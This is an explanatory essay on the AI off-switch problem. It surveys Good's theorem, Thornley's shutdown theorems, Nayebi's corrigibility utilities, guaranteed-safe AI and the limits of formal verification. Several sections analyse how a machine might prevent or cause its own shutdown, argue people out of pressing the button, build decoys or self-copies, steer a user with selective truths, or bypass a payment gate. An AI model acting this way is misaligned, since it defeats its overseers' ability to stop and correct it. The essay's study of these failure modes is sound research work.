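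With more than one person, even complete preferences aren't enough. The natural extension is for the machine to maximize the sum of everyone's utilities, but this requires measuring them on the same scale, which people's behavior doesn't reveal. If Harriet chooses the opera over a football match 73 percent of the time, the opera may be worth 10 more to her with β = 10, or 20 more with β = 20. Both fit her choices equally well. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* relies on this when it treats a wrong assumption about randomness as a rescaling of the reward. For one person, the rescaling is harmless because it leaves her ranking unchanged. But suppose Harriet is going out with her brother, and the match is worth 15 more to him. The machine should book the match if the opera is worth 10 more to Harriet, but the opera if it is worth 20 more.

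## When the machine follows a different decision rule

Most of the machines in the previous sections maximize expected utility and update by Bayes' rule, even when their models of Harriet are wrong. A machine that reasons differently may have no incentive to ask Harriet anything. But a designer could choose a different rule so that the machine leaves its off switch alone even when it is sure what she wants.

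### Good's theorem and its premises

The argument that an uncertain machine should ask is close to I. J. Good's 1967 theorem about free information. Suppose an agent must choose one action from a fixed list, and can first find out which of several possible pieces of evidence, E, is true. Write EU(f) for the expected utility of action f, and EU(f | E) for its expected utility once the agent has learned E. Good proved that

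Σ p(E) × max EU(f | E) ≥ max EU(f)

where each maximum runs over the actions on the list. The left side is the value of learning first, and the right side is the value of choosing now. To see why this holds, let f* be the best action now. The agent can still choose f* after learning E, so its best action at that point is worth at least EU(f* | E). Averaged over the possible evidence, EU(f* | E) is just EU(f*), the value of choosing now.

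Neth's statement of the theorem requires the agent to maximize expected utility and to be certain that it will *conditionalize*, meaning that it will replace each probability with the probability given E. The information must also be free in the strong sense that learning it changes neither the agent's options nor its utilities. Neth notes that a proposal might change what Harriet wants, which could give a machine a reason to make her preferences easier to satisfy. But his main doubts are about the two conditions on the agent.

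Some agents give extra weight to bad outcomes, as in a theory of risk by the philosopher Lara Buchak. Such an agent might value a gamble by starting from the worst outcome and adding each possible improvement, multiplied by the square of the chance of getting at least that much. Suppose a hotel is worth either 10 or −10 to Harriet, with equal probability, and her answer is wrong 20 percent of the time. Deferring then has a 40 percent chance of yielding 10, a 50 percent chance of yielding 0 and a 10 percent chance of yielding −10. Its expected utility is 3, so an ordinary machine asks. The risk-averse machine values deferring at

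−10 + 0.9² × 10 + 0.4² × 10 = −0.3

so it switches itself off without asking. It would refuse even to hear her answer. It knows that it would book after a yes, which it would then value at −10 + 0.8² × 20 = 2.8, and so hearing the answer leads to the same gamble.

A machine that does nothing is no great danger, but risk aversion can also make a machine act without asking. Suppose the machine is about to rebook Harriet's usual hotel, whose value it knows. If she refuses, she will pick another, which may turn out 10 better or 10 worse. With the same numbers, the risk-averse machine rebooks without checking with her. An expected-utility maximizer's choice depends only on the difference between acting and being off, while a risk-averse machine's choice also depends on which of the two is safe.

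*Ambiguity-averse* agents avoid options whose probabilities they don't know. Suppose the hotel is worth 12 or −10 with equal probability, and the machine knows only that Harriet's answers are right somewhere between 40 and 100 percent of the time. It judges each option by its lowest expected utility over that range. Booking is worth 1, while deferring could be worth as little as −0.6, so the machine books without asking. If it had estimated her accuracy at 70 percent, deferring would have been worth 2.7 and it would have asked.

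An agent may also doubt that it will update correctly. Neth points out that conditionalizing is computationally intractable in general, so real machines will at best approximate it. A sufficiently advanced machine would also recognize that it is a physical system whose updating can go wrong. In the hotel example with utilities from −10 to 90, suppose the machine thinks there is some chance that it would mishandle Harriet's answer and do the opposite of what it should. If that chance is above about 1.2 percent, the machine does better not to listen. The threshold is the same as when her answers mislead, because the outcome is the same whether the mistake is hers or the machine's.

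Despite these arguments, the off-switch theorem still holds if Harriet is perfectly rational and her answer takes effect automatically. Deferring is then at least as good as the alternatives for every value of U, so machines averse to risk or ambiguity would defer too, however they update. The arguments apply when her answer can mislead, or when the machine has to interpret it before obeying. A designer could also avoid these decision rules altogether. Neth replies that many people are sensitive to risk and ambiguity and may want their machines to be too, so ruling out such machines would be a significant drawback.

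### A machine with goals of its own

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, drops the assumption that the machine is trying to serve Harriet. He asks how to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves three theorems about why this is hard. They concern an agent with preferences over *trajectories* (complete sequences of states and actions) and over lotteries between them.

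In the setting of his First Theorem, the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent the press or try to cause it. These actions affect only the probability of a press. The theorem has six conditions:

- The agent's preference between two lotteries does not depend on which other lotteries are available.
- It predicts what it would do or get at the next step and takes this into account.
- It does not care in itself whether it has tried to manipulate the button.
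- It does not mind when probability shifts between outcomes it is indifferent between.
- Its preferences are transitive, so if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- It prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X and a lower chance of Y.

Such an agent will try to prevent the press if it prefers to stay on and to cause the press if it prefers to shut down. Suppose the chance of a press is 30 percent if the agent leaves the button alone and 10 percent if it tries to prevent the press. An agent that prefers to stay on will stay on 90 percent of the time if it interferes and 70 percent if it doesn't, so it always interferes.

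An agent with no preference about the button would avoid this result. The Second Theorem shows why such an agent is hard to build. It adds the condition of *completeness*, which means that for any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. If a complete and transitive agent is indifferent between X and Y, it prefers Z to Y whenever it prefers Z to X.

In Thornley's example, an agent can discover from 0 to 5 facts in either a short trajectory or a long one, and for a given length it prefers more facts to fewer. There are 36 ways to pair a short trajectory with a long one. The agent can be indifferent in at most 6 of these pairs, because each short trajectory can tie with only one long trajectory. In the other 30 or more, it prefers either the short or the long trajectory, so it has a reason to influence the button. An agent that distinguished fewer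 outcomes would have fewer such preferences but would also be less useful.

Interfering with a button usually takes time and resources, which might deter an agent. The Third Theorem concerns how much the agent would give up to interfere. Suppose it is patient enough to give up 50 facts now to discover 101 at the next step. Someone is about to press the button, and the agent can prevent this only by using the current step to do so. If it prevents the press, it discovers nothing now and 101 facts at the next step. If it doesn't, it discovers 50 facts now and then shuts down. Thornley assumes that the agent values an extra step with no discoveries the same as having already shut down. This is therefore the same trade it was already willing to make, so it prevents the press.

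The more patient an agent is, the more it will give up to stay on, because the benefits of staying on come later. An agent that values a fact at the next step half as much as a fact now will give up about 50 facts to prevent this press. One that values it nine tenths as much will give up about 91, and a perfectly patient agent will give up 101. By the same reasoning, an agent that would rather be off will give up facts to cause a press. A designer could make the agent impatient, but this would also make it less useful. Thornley's theorem doesn't show that manipulation is always worth what the agent must give up. He considers the key question for this approach to be whether manipulation could always require more than the agent is willing to give up.

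Thornley doubts that training an agent to dislike manipulating the button would provide real assurance. The agent might learn not to block the button but still argue people out of pressing it, build a decoy, or make a copy of itself that ignores the button. Trainers can punish each of these behaviors, but nobody understands AI systems well enough to tell whether the agent has learned a general aversion to manipulation or just a list of forbidden tricks. Nor can anyone tell whether the aversion is strong enough to survive an unusually attractive opportunity.

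### Incomplete preferences and strict priority

Thornley's theorems give designers a list of conditions to consider dropping, since an agent can be relied on to leave the button alone only if it violates at least one of them. He has been exploring agents that violate completeness, which means they have *preferential gaps*, pairs of options that they neither rank nor regard as equal. If an agent is indifferent between two options, a slight improvement to either makes the agent prefer it, but the same improvement need not create a preference when there is a preferential gap between them.

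The fact-discovering agent could then rank short trajectories against each other and long ones against each other, with a gap between every short trajectory and every long one. It would still be useful at any given length, but it would have no preference about the button in any of the 36 pairs. This removes its reason to interfere with the button but doesn't ensure that it won't, because an agent with no preference between two options may choose either. It would need a further rule, such as rejecting any option that leaves it with fewer facts no matter when the shutdown comes. Interference that reduces the number of facts it discovers would break that rule, since the agent would end up with fewer whether or not the button was still pressed.

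*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (December 2025) treats the human's preferences, instead of the machine's, as incomplete. It also reworks the off-switch game as a *signalling game*, in which one player has private information and sends a message, and the other acts on that message. Harriet's private information is her utility function and the random errors in her choices. Her message is a set of choices between pairs of options. The machine uses these choices to compute a probability distribution over her possible utility functions. It then considers replacing her current option with a new one, and can make the change, keep the current option or defer to her.

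Whether deferring is optimal depends on the machine's uncertainty and Harriet's rationality:

| | Harriet is rational | Harriet makes errors |
|---|---|---|
| Machine is certain | Ties with the best alternative | Never optimal |
| Machine is uncertain | Always optimal | Optimal if the value of her information outweighs her errors |

These results match those of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, but here the uncertainty comes from a working learning method instead of a prior over U that the designer writes down. The test used 1,000 simulated humans, each of whom made 30 error-prone choices. Machines that kept even a rough distribution over utility functions sometimes deferred, while a machine that kept only the most probable function, much as a standard neural network would, never did. So the designer no longer has to guess how much Harriet will like a particular hotel. But the proof assumes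 that both players know the prior over utility functions and the size of her errors, and these too could be wrong.

The tie in the table also breaks if answering lowers Harriet's utility at all. A machine that is certain of her utility then never defers, even if she is perfectly rational. The paper therefore advises a human who values her supervisory role not to count her own messages to the machine as lowering her utility.

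The same paper explains why Thornley's problem arises and proposes a solution. Suppose Harriet's preference about shutdown doesn't depend on the task or on what she has just told the machine. The utility of an outcome is then the value of the task plus a fixed value for being off, and the machine will always lean towards shutdown or always away from it. The fixed value therefore has to be replaced with a value for doing as she says. A finite value is still not enough, because if obedience is worth 100, the machine will evade shutdown to complete a task worth 101.

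The paper therefore makes the utilities *lexicographic*. The machine compares options by obedience first, and considers the task only when they tie. Such preferences are *non-Archimedean*, because no amount of the lower good adds up to any amount of the higher one. This solves the problem in the model, though the paper concedes that preferences which depend on the instruction are hard to learn from data. Strict priority is also awkward when the machine is unsure of its surroundings. If slightly worse phone reception on one route to the hotel raises the chance of missing a shutdown command by one in a billion, the machine must take the other route, however long the detour is.

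### Five utilities in order of priority

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gets a similar priority from finite weights. Nayebi, who works at Carnegie Mellon University, starts from the partially observable off-switch game and lets the machine send messages to the human. Its reward is a weighted sum of five utilities:

1. *Deference* is +1 if the machine waits for the human's answer and −1 if it acts without asking or switches itself off.
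2. *Switch access* is a penalty for changing the chance that the off switch works.
3. *Truthfulness* is +1 if everything the machine tells the human is true and −1 otherwise.
4. *Low impact* is a penalty for changing the prospects of a range of other goals, which stands in for irreversible harm.
5. *Task reward* measures ordinary usefulness and lies between −B and B.

Call the weights α₁ to α₅, in decreasing order. The theorem also requires certain gaps between them, of which the most important is

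α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅

If B is 1 and the smallest low-impact penalty is 0.5, the weights 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1 satisfy all the requirements. If the machine waits, its worst score is 10 − 6 − 5 − 1 = −2, which it gets by lying, having the greatest possible impact and failing at the task. If it acts without asking, it scores at most −10 + 6 + 1 = −3, even if it does everything else perfectly. Waiting is therefore always better. By similar arguments, telling the truth beats lying and having no impact beats having some.

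In Nayebi's single-round theorem, an optimal machine always waits, leaves the switch working, tells the truth and minimizes its impact, and only then pursues the task. This holds whatever the human's error rate is and whatever each side knows. Instead of uncertainty about human preferences, the theorem assumes a direct reward for waiting, large enough to outweigh everything else. This makes the result more robust than the one by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, but it also makes the machine less selective about when to defer. A car with these utilities would wait for the toddler's permission. The machine would also ask about every step, like Freedman and Gleave's household robot.

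Truthfulness doesn't prevent the machine from steering Harriet either. Among the true messages with the least impact, the machine sends the one with the highest expected task reward. If that reward overvalues bookings, it may tell her about the hotel's pool and leave out the nightclub. Nayebi relies on the low-impact penalty to block true but misleading messages that lead towards irreversible outcomes. An unpleasant weekend isn't irreversible, so the penalty may not block this message.

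### Corrigible but not beneficial

Nayebi's Proposition 2 states that corrigibility and net benefit are logically independent, and he proves it with two examples. In the first, the proposed action is worth −2 to the human and switching the machine off is worth −1, but she approves everything. A perfectly corrigible machine asks, she says yes, and she gets −2 instead of −1. In the second, the action has a small positive value and switching the machine off is worth 0. The machine disables its off switch and acts without asking, which benefits her but isn't corrigible.

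To recover a benefit, Nayebi adds two assumptions from earlier work by Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt. The human must be *vigilant*, meaning she switches the machine off whenever its action has a lower expected value than being off, given what she knows. Being off must also have an expected value of at least zero. A machine with the five utilities then has an expected value of at least zero for her.

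Assuming that the human is vigilant requires much of the same rationality as the off-switch theorem, but now only the benefit depends on it. In the original game, if the human often makes mistakes, the machine could stop deferring to her and the benefit could be lost too. Nayebi's machine still defers to her, so somebody could retrain her or put a more careful person in charge.

### Learned utilities and many rounds

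A real machine would have to learn the five utilities and would do so imperfectly. For a single round, Nayebi bounds the probability that it acts without approval, switches itself off, lies or has an avoidable impact:

Pr(violation) ≤ C × (planning error + 4 × model error)

Larger gaps between the weights make the constant C smaller. With the weights above, C is 3.2, so if both errors are 0.01, the bound is 16 percent.

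Nayebi's abstract describes the learning error as a mean-squared error, which is an average, but the theorem requires a limit on the model error in every possible history. A network can have a tiny average error and still misjudge the rare situation in which disabling the switch looks attractive. The theorem also measures the planning error by the true utilities, so it assumes the machine's behavior is already close to optimal by the standard its designers intended.

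The guarantee becomes much weaker over many rounds. The bound now contains the factor

1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γ^(T−1)

where T is the number of rounds and γ is the discount factor. Future rewards can tempt the machine to break a rule now, so the proof also requires γ to be small enough for the immediate penalty to outweigh them. Nayebi puts the limit at 1/3 at best if the designer adjusts only the weights. The order of the weights makes it stricter than that. The safety margin for low impact is less than α₄, while the largest possible reward in one round is more than 4α₄, and the proof's condition then fails unless γ is below 1/9. If γ is 1/20, the factor for five rounds is already about 168,000. For more patient machines, Nayebi suggests clipping the rewards but does not work out the resulting bound.

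His guarantee of net benefit over many rounds applies in almost no case. It requires the worst expected task reward in any safe situation to be at least B, the highest possible task reward, and even then it allows no error. If learning and planning are perfect, however, the chance of a violation is zero over any number of rounds. This also holds for copies the machine makes of itself, because by assumption they inherit its utilities.

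An attacker might overwrite those utilities, so Nayebi also asks whether a program could check any agent afterwards. He proves that no program can decide, for every agent and every environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. The proof uses the halting problem, the question of whether a program will ever stop. For any program, one can build an agent that idles while the program runs and misbehaves if it stops. A perfect checker could tell whether that agent ever misbehaves, and so whether the program ever stops. Alan Turing showed that no program can do this for all programs. Nayebi's result rules out a universal checker, but it doesn't rule out proofs about a particular design, such as his own theorem.

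He also argues that checking becomes feasible if the inspector looks only a limited number of steps ahead. He defines safety as a zero probability of violation within those steps. But the test in his proof simulates the agent repeatedly, adds noise to protect privacy, and classifies the agent as safe if the estimated violation rate is below a quarter, so an agent that misbehaved in one run out of ten would usually pass.

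Nayebi's claims for the design have become more modest. In 2025 he called it the first implementable framework for corrigibility. In a workshop version of *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, published in February 2026, he calls it the first complete formal solution in the off-switch game and says it is not a ready-to-use solution for current large language models. This version also compares the machine's impact with what would have happened if it had done nothing, so that outside changes it didn't cause aren't counted.

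### When more autonomy does no harm

*The Oversight Game* models a machine that decides at each step whether to act alone or ask, while a human decides whether to trust it or oversee it. The machine may have its own payoffs. The theorem concerns *potential games*, in which there is a single function that changes by exactly as much as a player's payoff whenever that player alone changes policy. If the human's payoff also meets a structural condition, any switch from asking to acting alone that benefits the machine leaves the human no worse off.

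The further condition is essential. Suppose that acting alone raises the machine's payoff by 1 and lowers Harriet's by 10, whether she trusts it or oversees it. This is still a potential game, with the machine's payoff as the potential function, because nothing Harriet does changes either payoff. In general, her payoff is the potential function plus a part that depends only on the machine's policy, and the further condition must ensure that this part doesn't fall by more than the machine gains. The guarantee is also only relative to the earlier situation, so it doesn't ensure that the machine asks in dangerous situations, or that the human was doing well when it did ask.

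### Where the burden goes

| Result | Assumptions | Conclusion | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good's theorem | Expected-utility maximizer, certain to conditionalize; free information | Learning first is never worse than choosing now | That the machine obeys the answer |
| First and Second Theorems on the shutdown button | Complete, transitive preferences and other consistency conditions | An agent that distinguishes enough outcomes to be useful will often try to control the button | That a useful agent can break a condition and stay safe |
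| Third Theorem on the shutdown button | Complete, transitive preferences and some patience | The agent would give up earlier gains to control the button, and more if it is more patient | That manipulation will be cheap enough to tempt it |
| Signalling game | Both players know the prior and the size of the human's errors | An uncertain machine defers to a rational human; a certain one never defers to a human who errs | That a real machine has the right prior and error model |
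| Five utilities, one round | Exact utilities, large enough weight gaps, optimal machine | The machine always waits and tells the truth | That designers can measure these utilities, and that the human answers well |
| Five utilities, many rounds | Small errors in every history; steep discounting | The chance of a violation has an upper bound | A useful bound for a patient machine, and net benefit with any error |
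| *The Oversight Game* | Potential game and a condition on the human's payoff | A gain for the machine from acting alone does not harm the human | That real payoffs fit, and that the machine asks when it should |

Neth describes a dilemma for anyone who wants such guarantees. Strong assumptions about the machine lead to interesting theorems, but real machines may not satisfy those assumptions. Nothing in the design of current language models, for example, obviously corresponds to a rule like maximizing expected utility. Weak assumptions cover more machines, but little can be proved from them. He leaves open whether some assumptions are weak enough to be realistic and strong enough to be useful. He isn't reassured that a machine might almost always defer, since a single failure could be irreversible.

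Thornley's conditions help show what each design depends on. The machine in the off-switch game falls outside his First Theorem because Harriet's press carries information. If the machine prevents a press, it stays on in cases where she would have stopped it, so it can expect less from staying on. This reasoning depends on the machine having a sound model of her. Nayebi's machine falls outside the theorem because its preferences depend directly on whether it waited, which violates Thornley's third condition. Thornley thinks training can't ensure that a machine has such preferences. His worry that a learned aversion might not be general enough corresponds to Nayebi's assumption that the error is small in every history, and his worry about the aversion's strength corresponds to the weight gaps.

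Nayebi's design simplifies the designer's job in one respect, because waiting for an answer is far easier to define than what is good for Harriet. In the single-round game, the machine will still wait if the designer gets Harriet's tastes, her error rate and the machine's prior wrong. But Harriet now has to judge each proposal herself, and she has to be vigilant every time the machine asks.

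## What can be proved about a deployed system

These theorems describe what a hypothetical machine would do, given its specified beliefs, utilities and decision rule. To apply a theorem to a deployed system, developers would first have to show that the system matches the machine in the proof.

### From the modeled agent to the trained network

Developers train a language model rather than write its decision rule. They choose a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and a training procedure gradually changes the weights so that the network scores better on a huge collection of examples. Nothing in this procedure shows that the trained network holds a prior over Harriet's utilities, calculates Δ, or picks the option with the highest expected utility. Unless someone shows that it does all three, the off-switch theorem doesn't apply to it.

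Training a network on the off-switch game wouldn't guarantee that it learns to defer. In Neth's version of the hotel example, asking Harriet is worth 40.5 and booking without asking is worth 40. A network that overestimates the value of booking by 2 percent puts it at 40.8, so it books. Each mistake lowers the network's score by only 0.5, so training does little to correct it. The network is therefore least likely to learn to ask when asking is only slightly better than booking.

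Russell also worries about language models, which learn largely by imitating human writing. People pursue goals, so he expects a good imitator to end up with similar goals and to pursue them for itself instead of helping people achieve theirs. His example is a chatbot that tries to persuade a user to marry it. Language models do not yet reliably accept being stopped. OpenAI reports that its earlier models gave up when they hit a technical barrier, while a newer one often kept trying to get past it.

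Even a developer who wanted to build the modeled machine exactly would usually be unable to. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern et al., 2014) studies an assistant that watches a person pursue a goal it cannot see and chooses actions to help her. The paper proves that finding the best action is PSPACE-complete, even if every action has a predictable effect. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest of those a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and solving them may take an astronomical amount of time. Practical assistants, such as those trained with AssistanceZero, therefore approximate the best policy, and a theorem about the best policy applies to them only if someone also bounds the approximation error.

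Such a bound is sometimes available. Fern and colleagues give one for a restricted case in which the person can ignore unhelpful actions. A simple short-sighted rule may do worse than an assistant that knows the goal, but the gap is at most the entropy of the goal distribution, which measures how uncertain the goal was at the start.

### What a physical machine does that its model leaves out

Cryptographers can prove that an eavesdropper who sees only the encrypted messages could not recover the secret key in any reasonable time, provided certain mathematical problems are hard. But an attacker may also be able to measure how long the computer takes, how much power it draws and what noise it makes. A simple way to decrypt an RSA message is to go through the key one binary digit at a time. The computer squares a number for each digit and does an extra multiplication whenever the digit is 1,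 so a key with more 1s takes longer. In 1996 Paul Kocher showed that an attacker who times many decryptions can work out the digits one after another. The proof is still correct, but it applies only to attackers who see nothing except the messages.

Attackers can also change what a machine does. Repeatedly reading one row of a memory chip can flip bits in neighboring rows, an effect known as Rowhammer. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) notes that attackers have hacked some formally verified systems through physical weaknesses in the hardware.

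Theorems about deference usually make a similar assumption, that the machine's beliefs and utilities are separate from the world it acts on, so nothing in the world can alter them. In a real computer, the beliefs and utilities are stored in memory like any other data. A machine that can access that memory, or anyone who breaks into the machine, has options that the off-switch game doesn't include.

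### World model, specification, verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes a kind of proof that doesn't require the system to be an ideal agent. Its seventeen authors include Russell and two other prominent AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark. A "guaranteed safe" system comes with a quantitative guarantee built from three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings.
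- A safety specification states precisely which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a certificate that the system meets the specification, relative to the world model. This can be a full proof or an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. World models range from none, through trained simulators that nobody can interpret, to models proved consistent with the laws of physics. Specifications range from the verdicts of human judges to a formal account of everything people might want. Verifiers range from those that run ad hoc tests to those that produce proofs short enough for a person to check. Only verifiers near the top of that scale would give the strong guarantees that Dalrymple and colleagues want.

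Dalrymple and colleagues list assistance games among the possible sources of a specification. A developer could try to verify that a system is provably beneficial to the human within the game, but they acknowledge that the world model must then include assumptions about how the human's behavior relates to her preferences. Skalse, one of the two lead authors, had already shown with Abate that there is little room for error in such assumptions.

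A small example shows what a certificate covers. Suppose Harriet's booking program is now a large language model that can send payment requests, and she wants it never to charge her card more than $2,000 a month. Nobody can prove this about the language model, so its developer puts a small program, a gate, between the model and the payment company. The gate keeps a running total S of the payments it has let through this month. When a request for an amount c arrives, the gate checks whether c is positive and S + c is at most 2,000. If so, it forwards the request and adds c to S. Otherwise, it refuses the request.

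Let C be the amount actually charged to the card this month. The specification is that C never exceeds 2,000. In the world model, S and C both start at zero, and the language model may send any requests in any order. The world model also assumes that the payment company charges exactly the amount in each forwarded request, once, and that there is no other way to charge the card. The proof is by induction. Suppose S = C ≤ 2,000 before a request. If the gate refuses the request, nothing changes. If it forwards the request, S and C both rise by c, and the total is still at most 2,000. So the limit holds after every request.

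This holds whatever the language model outputs, even if it is trying to overspend. Dalrymple and colleagues stress the advantage that the verifier doesn't need to know how the AI was built or be able to interpret it.

The certificate still depends on the world model. Suppose the developer forgot to require that c be positive. A request for −500 would then lower S by 500. If the payment company ignores negative amounts, C stays the same, and the language model can overspend by $500. If the world model includes the fact that the company ignores negative amounts, the proof fails at that step and reveals the bug, but if it wrongly treats negative requests as refunds, the proof succeeds despite the bug.

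Other gaps would remain even if the gate had no bugs. The payment company might charge twice after a dropped connection. The language model might find Harriet's card number in an old email and pay a hotel directly, much as Carey's faulty machine bypassed the switch to reach its payoff. And the program could spend $2,000 on a hotel she hates and still be within the limit, because the specification covers only the money.

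Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for doubts about the world model. If it is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a system that someone has proved safe for n steps will actually be safe with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)^n

Suppose the payment company departs from the model in at most one booking in 1,000. Over 40 bookings, the spending limit holds with a probability of at least 96 percent. Over 5,000 bookings, this lower bound drops below 1 percent, and keeping it at 99 percent would require a departure rate ε of about two in a million. The actual probabilities may be higher, because a double charge breaks the limit only if Harriet is already close to it. The value of ε comes from evidence about payment companies, not from the proof. An attacker could also look for the conditions in which the model is wrong, so a failure rate measured in ordinary use may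 not hold under attack.

Harriet is harder to model than a payment company. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build an interpretable, highly accurate model of human behavior, since such a model would amount to an artificial general intelligence. They suggest that the verifier instead check the specification against everything a person might do. This works for the spending limit, which the gate enforces whatever Harriet clicks, but it would not work for the off-switch theorem, because a human who might do anything might approve every bad hotel and refuse every good one.

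The gate could include a stop button. Once Harriet presses it, the gate refuses every request, and proving this takes one more line. The proof requires no assumptions about the machine's prior or its incentive to defer, so the gate resembles the small verified module that Carey wanted. But the proof covers only what passes through the gate, and the machine may still have an incentive to go around it.

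*The Oversight Game* also leaves a pretrained model unchanged and adds a layer around it, but in its setup the AI decides whether to ask the human, who can't override it if it doesn't ask. The guarantee therefore depends on the AI's incentives. Training with this method reduced safety violations in trials with two language models of 30 billion parameters each, but the theorem doesn't establish that the trained networks would behave the same way elsewhere.

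Developers can also limit what they have to prove. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest monitoring a system for signs that its world model is wrong, and switching to a simpler verified backup if it is. A backup is needed when the system can't safely be turned off, as with the controller of a self-driving car on the motorway. They also suggest making n smaller by using certificates that expire, so that the system shuts down or goes into a safe mode unless someone verifies it again.

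### Red lines and proof-carrying code

Russell's red lines specify what a system must never do. His examples include replicating without permission, breaking into other computers, and advising terrorists on how to build biological weapons. He wants the lines to be clear enough for a computer to detect violations, and he puts the burden of proof on the developer. An off switch and a detector that nobody can remove would serve as backups.

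Companies object that no one can make high-confidence statements about their systems, and Russell replies that this is a consequence of the technology they chose. He compares them to an aviation industry that breeds ever larger birds to carry people, then complains that the regulator wants proof that the birds won't eat their passengers.

To stop people from running unsafe systems anyway, he proposes *proof-carrying code*, which George Necula and Peter Lee developed in the 1990s. The owner of a computer sets a rule, such as that a program may use only its own area of memory. The developer sends the program with a proof that it obeys the rule. The computer works out from the program what statement must be true for it to obey the rule, and runs the program only if the attached proof establishes that statement. If someone tampers with the program on the way, the statement changes and the old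 proof usually no longer establishes it. If the proof still does, the altered program obeys the rule too.

Russell wants hardware to perform this check, so no central authority would need to approve software. He also suggests that approved software should not run on hardware that doesn't check, so that people have a reason to switch.

Some of his red lines are better suited to this than others. Whether a program sends large files to other computers is a property of the program, and a rule against it would block the most obvious way for an AI system to copy itself. Whether a program can break into another computer also depends on that computer's flaws. Whether an answer helps someone build a biological weapon depends on biology and what the person already knows. The checker can verify a proof about any of these, but for the last two, someone must first supply a model of the world outside the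 program.

Russell also suggests building *formal oracles*, systems that only choose the next valid step in a mathematical proof. Such a system can't output a false claim about what follows from its inputs, because every step has to be valid. He thinks formal oracles would be reasonably easy to prove safe and still be economically valuable.

Tegmark and Steve Omohundro go further in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), calling such systems in its subtitle the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. They argue mainly that no machine, however intelligent, can do what is mathematically impossible, so a proof will hold against attackers far more capable than the people who wrote it. This is correct as long as the proof's premises are true. A capable attacker would therefore try to make a premise false, as a Rowhammer attack does.

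Tegmark and Omohundro propose extending the proofs down to the hardware. They would start with simple sensors, memory chips and processors, each with a physics-based proof that it meets its specification and reveals tampering, then combine these into larger systems. A sensor, for example, might erase its secret keys if anyone opened it. Their other examples include DNA synthesizers that cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips that work only in a permitted place, stop after a set time or have a remote off switch. Such a switch wouldn't depend on the AI's goals, provided the AI couldn't move to other hardware.

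### What people have verified so far

The existing proofs concern much smaller systems or much narrower properties than these proposals:

| System | Size | What the proof establishes | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4, the core of an operating system | 8,700 lines of C | The code behaves as its specification requires | In the original proof, the compiler, the processor and some assembly code |
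| Aircraft collision-avoidance networks | 45 networks of 300 neurons each | The advice follows certain rules over set ranges of inputs | Exact arithmetic and accurate sensors |
| Cruise-control network | 5 layers of 20 neurons | The car keeps a safe distance for five seconds | A model of both cars and how the one in front brakes |
| Network that picks the largest of several numbers | One-layer transformer | Its accuracy is at least a certain figure | That the computer runs the network as described |

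Gerwin Klein and colleagues published the seL4 proof in 2009, and later work removed the need to trust the compiler. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues verified properties of the aircraft networks, which have about 13,000 weights each. For example, they proved that a network never outputs an all-clear when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Their tool also found inputs for which some networks violated other properties. They also proved that checking even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete.

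Later tools can handle image classifiers with millions of weights, but they typically prove only that tiny changes to a given picture will not change its label. Even these proofs can fail in practice. In 2021 Kai Jia and Martin Rinard constructed inputs that violated the guarantees proved for verified networks. They could do this because the verifiers didn't properly account for the way computers round numbers.

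The last row of the table comes from Jason Gross and colleagues, who used their understanding of how a small transformer works internally to shorten the proofs about it. Large language models are also transformers, but they have many layers and billions of weights. The small transformer's task, picking the largest number, has an exact specification, but nobody has one for helping Harriet plan a good holiday.

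### What AI-written proofs make cheaper

The seL4 proof took about 20 person-years and ran to about 200,000 lines, or 23 lines of proof for every line of C. AI systems that write proofs could greatly reduce this work, and nobody would have to trust them. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that although proofs are hard to find, a program of a few hundred lines can check them, so a sound checker would reject an invalid proof even if the prover were mistaken or dishonest. They also argue that once a good specification and a verification method exist, developers could check each new system with little extra work, whereas they would have to repeat a full set of tests every time.

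The checker can't verify that the theorem is the one people needed. If an AI translates Harriet's request as "no single charge exceeds $2,000", it can write a valid proof for a gate that lets through ten charges of $1,900. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI could help here too, by criticizing specifications and finding cases where two versions give different results. A person shown the ten charges would notice the mistake at once, but she would still have to decide which version is right, and someone would still have to find out how the payment company behaves.

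The same problem affects their proposal to replace old software with verified versions. An AI would read the old code, infer what it was meant to do, and write a new program that provably does that. If the AI mistakes a bug for intended behavior, the new program will have the bug too, along with a proof that it behaves as specified.

### The dispute over formal verification

Dickson argues in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* that proofs apply to systems of symbols and can't guarantee what happens in the physical world. His example is the lander that put the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a tool called PropCheck to guarantee that bugs in the onboard software wouldn't cause a failure. This didn't guarantee that the landing would succeed, or that the software would work if a transistor failed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis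 software accounts for about 20 percent of the risk. If so, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50 to about 40 percent.

He makes a similar argument about proving that a DNA sequence is harmless. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, made of two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and the effects of a new virus can take years to appear. Simulating a body would also need accurate starting data, and Google's map of about one millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes. Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, likewise says that the proposals would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He broadly supports using AI to build verified software but doesn't think it can substitute for work on AI safety.

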